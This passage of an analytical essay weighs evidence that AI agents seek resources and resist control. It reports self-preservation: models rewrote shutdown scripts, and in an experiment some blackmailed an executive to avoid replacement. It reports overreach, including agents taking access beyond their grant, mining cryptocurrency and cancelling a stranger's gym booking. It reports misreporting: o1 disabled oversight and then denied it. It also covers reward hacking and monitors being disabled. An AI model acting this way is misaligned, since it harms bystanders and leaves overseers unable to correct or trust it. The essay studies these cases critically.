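The attack served the agents' goal as they understood it, nobody had asked for it, and at least some of them adjusted their behaviour to how useful it seemed. But the agents were all taking the same test, so the attack alone can't show that different goals lead to the same behaviour. OpenAI's review of earlier training is better evidence for this. Besides the agents that sought spreadsheet files and protein data, it describes one that had to publish a post with a particular timestamp through an interface that couldn't set one. The agent took full control of its machine and changed the time directly. These agents had unrelated tasks, but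 all tried to get more access than OpenAI had given them. This is evidence of convergence, but only on one kind of means, and only among agents that OpenAI had trained in similar ways.

### ROME and smaller incidents

The developers of ROME, a language-model agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported a case that looks even more like the theory's standard examples. During reinforcement learning, the agent diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised network connection. They wrote that no prompt included a request for either action and that neither was necessary for the tasks. They described the events as instrumental side effects of training the agent to use tools.

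Nobody asked ROME to seek computing power or money, the resources that Omohundro would expect an agent to seek. But the developers' description doesn't establish what the money was for. ROME may have expected it to help with a task, or it may have lost track of the task and adopted another aim. It may also have repeated a pattern from its training data without any plan. Records of its reasoning just before it began mining could help settle this, as could a test of whether it still mined when money was of no use. ROME clearly took resources, but without such evidence it remains uncertain whether an instrumental drive was the reason.

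Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The assistant discovered that it could cancel other people's places and removed a stranger from the list. It harmed someone to finish its task but gained nothing it could use for the next one, so the case shows overreach without any drive for power.

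OpenAI has also disclosed that its models went beyond their intended boundaries and reached the public internet in tests run by two outside organisations. These incidents were separate from the Hugging Face attack, which makes it harder to dismiss that attack as a one-off. But they took place during cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how the models behave in other work.

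### Experiments on shutdown

Experimenters can repeat a situation and change one thing at a time, which is rarely possible with an incident. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews the best-known experiments on shutdown and replacement.

In May 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Without an instruction to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. With that instruction, it still interfered in 7 of 100, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be about 3% to 14%. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied.

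The set-up resembles Russell's coffee robot, since a model can't solve the remaining problems once it is off. The large drop suggests that o3 mostly treated the script as an obstacle that nobody had told it to respect. In October, Palisade made the instructions clearer and added that accepting shutdown took priority over everything else. Resistance fell but persisted in most of the models, and xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time.

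Models also resisted more when Palisade told them that they would never run again after being shut down. This looks like a survival drive, but the simplest instrumental explanation doesn't predict it. A model that cares only about finishing its current task has the same reason to resist shutdown whether or not someone restarts it later. The warning should matter only to a model that has goals beyond the current task, values its own existence, or is playing a character that does.

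A useful control would be to trigger the shutdown after the last problem. Interference at that point would be consistent with a survival goal, but not with resisting shutdown only to finish the problems.

In December 2025, Palisade repeated its simulated-computer tests with a robot and again found some resistance to shutdown. Instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it. The result suggests that the behaviour isn't limited to models that work only with text and code, though it doesn't show why models resist.

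### Replacement and conflicting goals

In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which 16 models from several companies worked on ordinary business tasks in a simulated company's email system. In one version, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and that he was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar in at least some scenarios.

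Nobody had asked the models to blackmail anyone, but doing so would have served their goals. The researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful options, so the results show what models might do under extreme pressure, not how often they would do it in a real workplace. Anthropic stressed this and reported that it hadn't seen such behaviour in real use. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

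Apollo Research ran related tests on OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. It gave o1 a strongly worded goal, then let it find internal messages about its oversight or replacement. The model tried to disable the oversight in about 5% of runs, and tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2%. In another test, where its assigned goal conflicted with what the user wanted, o1 secretly altered the results to suit the assigned goal in 19% of runs. When researchers asked o1 about its actions, it denied them or gave a different explanation in 99% of cases.

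When Apollo removed the strong wording about the goal, the rate of attempts to disable oversight fell below 1%. An instrumental drive would explain this, because a system that gives its goal more weight has more reason to avoid being replaced. Obedience would explain it equally well, since a model might treat an emphatic instruction as permission to ignore everything else. To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the wording emphatic and vary whether disabling oversight would help achieve the goal. Apollo said its tests measured whether o1 could scheme, not whether it was inclined to.

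### Rival explanations

The simplest rival explanation is that the models misunderstood their instructions. This explains much of o3's behaviour, because its resistance fell sharply when Palisade told it to allow the shutdown. It can't explain the Hugging Face attack, because the agents' instructions limited them to one flaw and they discussed this limit at length. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued anyway, partly because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part.

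Instructions can still make a big difference when misunderstanding isn't the cause. After the incident, OpenAI built a new evaluation that measures how often models break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI gives customers. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about research inside AI companies, where models often run without these protections.

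Another possibility is that the models are playing a role. Emails that show the same executive planning a shutdown and hiding an affair read like the start of a thriller, and a model trained to continue text might write the expected next scene. If models blackmailed people mainly because they saw the scenario as fiction, they should do it less when they believe it is real. In Anthropic's experiment, however, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real.

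That finding counts against deliberate play-acting, but it doesn't rule out a subtler kind, where the model plays a character who believes the situation is real. Another natural explanation is that models behave better when they suspect a test. If so, the published rates could understate how often the models would misbehave outside tests.

A better-supported explanation is that training rewards models for finishing tasks. Palisade suggested that training on maths and coding problems, which mostly rewards correct final answers, may teach models to work around obstacles. OpenAI found direct evidence of this in its own training. An agent told to recreate a hidden software library found a way to copy the original, and training rewarded it for the result. During one of the training runs for the main model in the Hugging Face attack, attempts to probe surrounding systems became more common.

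This explanation is more compatible with the theory of drives than it seems, because reward explains where a tendency came from and the theory describes what the tendency does once a system has it. Training could have produced an agent that works out when extra access would help, or one that looks for access out of habit. Kokotajlo and colleagues' account of Agent-4 begins with the first kind of agent and ends with something like the second. OpenAI could tell the two apart by giving agents solvable tasks in which outside access was available but plainly useless, and checking how often they sought it.

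Models may also have learned to misbehave from text about misbehaving AI, as HQU does in Branwen's story. Their training data includes decades of science fiction about machines that resist being shut down, as well as the theory of instrumental drives. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 study that Chin describes, Anthropic trained Claude on discussions of AI safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI, and the rate of blackmail in the study's test fell from 65% to 19%. More recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test.

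So text about AI can change how a model behaves, but this doesn't show that such text caused the blackmail, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. The training also combined stories with principles, so the stories may not account for the whole effect. A cleaner test would train two otherwise identical models, one of them without any text about misaligned AI, and put both through the same experiments. If the two resisted shutdown equally often, the text would not be the main cause.

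The improvement was also fairly specific. Anthropic later identified four other kinds of misconduct in simulated high-stakes work, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. Chin concludes that when developers suppress one behaviour, the same underlying motive will produce another. That might be true, but these cases don't establish it, because helping a user commit fraud may have nothing to do with protecting a goal.

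### Long-term power-seeking

Evidence that AI systems overreach is much stronger than evidence that they seek lasting power. *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of a METR report from May, states that at least 16% of agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, but that no company had found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking in production. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues cite an earlier review that found many examples of systems exploiting badly specified goals but no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking. They think the likely reason is that the systems weren't yet sophisticated enough.

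If that is the reason, we can infer little about more capable systems from the absence of such cases. We would learn more from a system that understood how power would help it, had a good chance of getting it, and did not seek it. The Hugging Face agents had considerable access and used it to study a scorer, but this is weak evidence of restraint because the published accounts give no sign that they considered anything more ambitious.

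Companies might also miss power-seeking. According to *AI Safety Assessment*, 25 of 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception, and testers found simple ways to disable the systems that monitor agents. However, the summary attributes agents' adversarial behaviour in toy scenarios to artificial incentives rather than misaligned goals. METR assessed agents from February and March 2026, months before the Hugging Face attack, so its findings may not hold for later, more capable agents.
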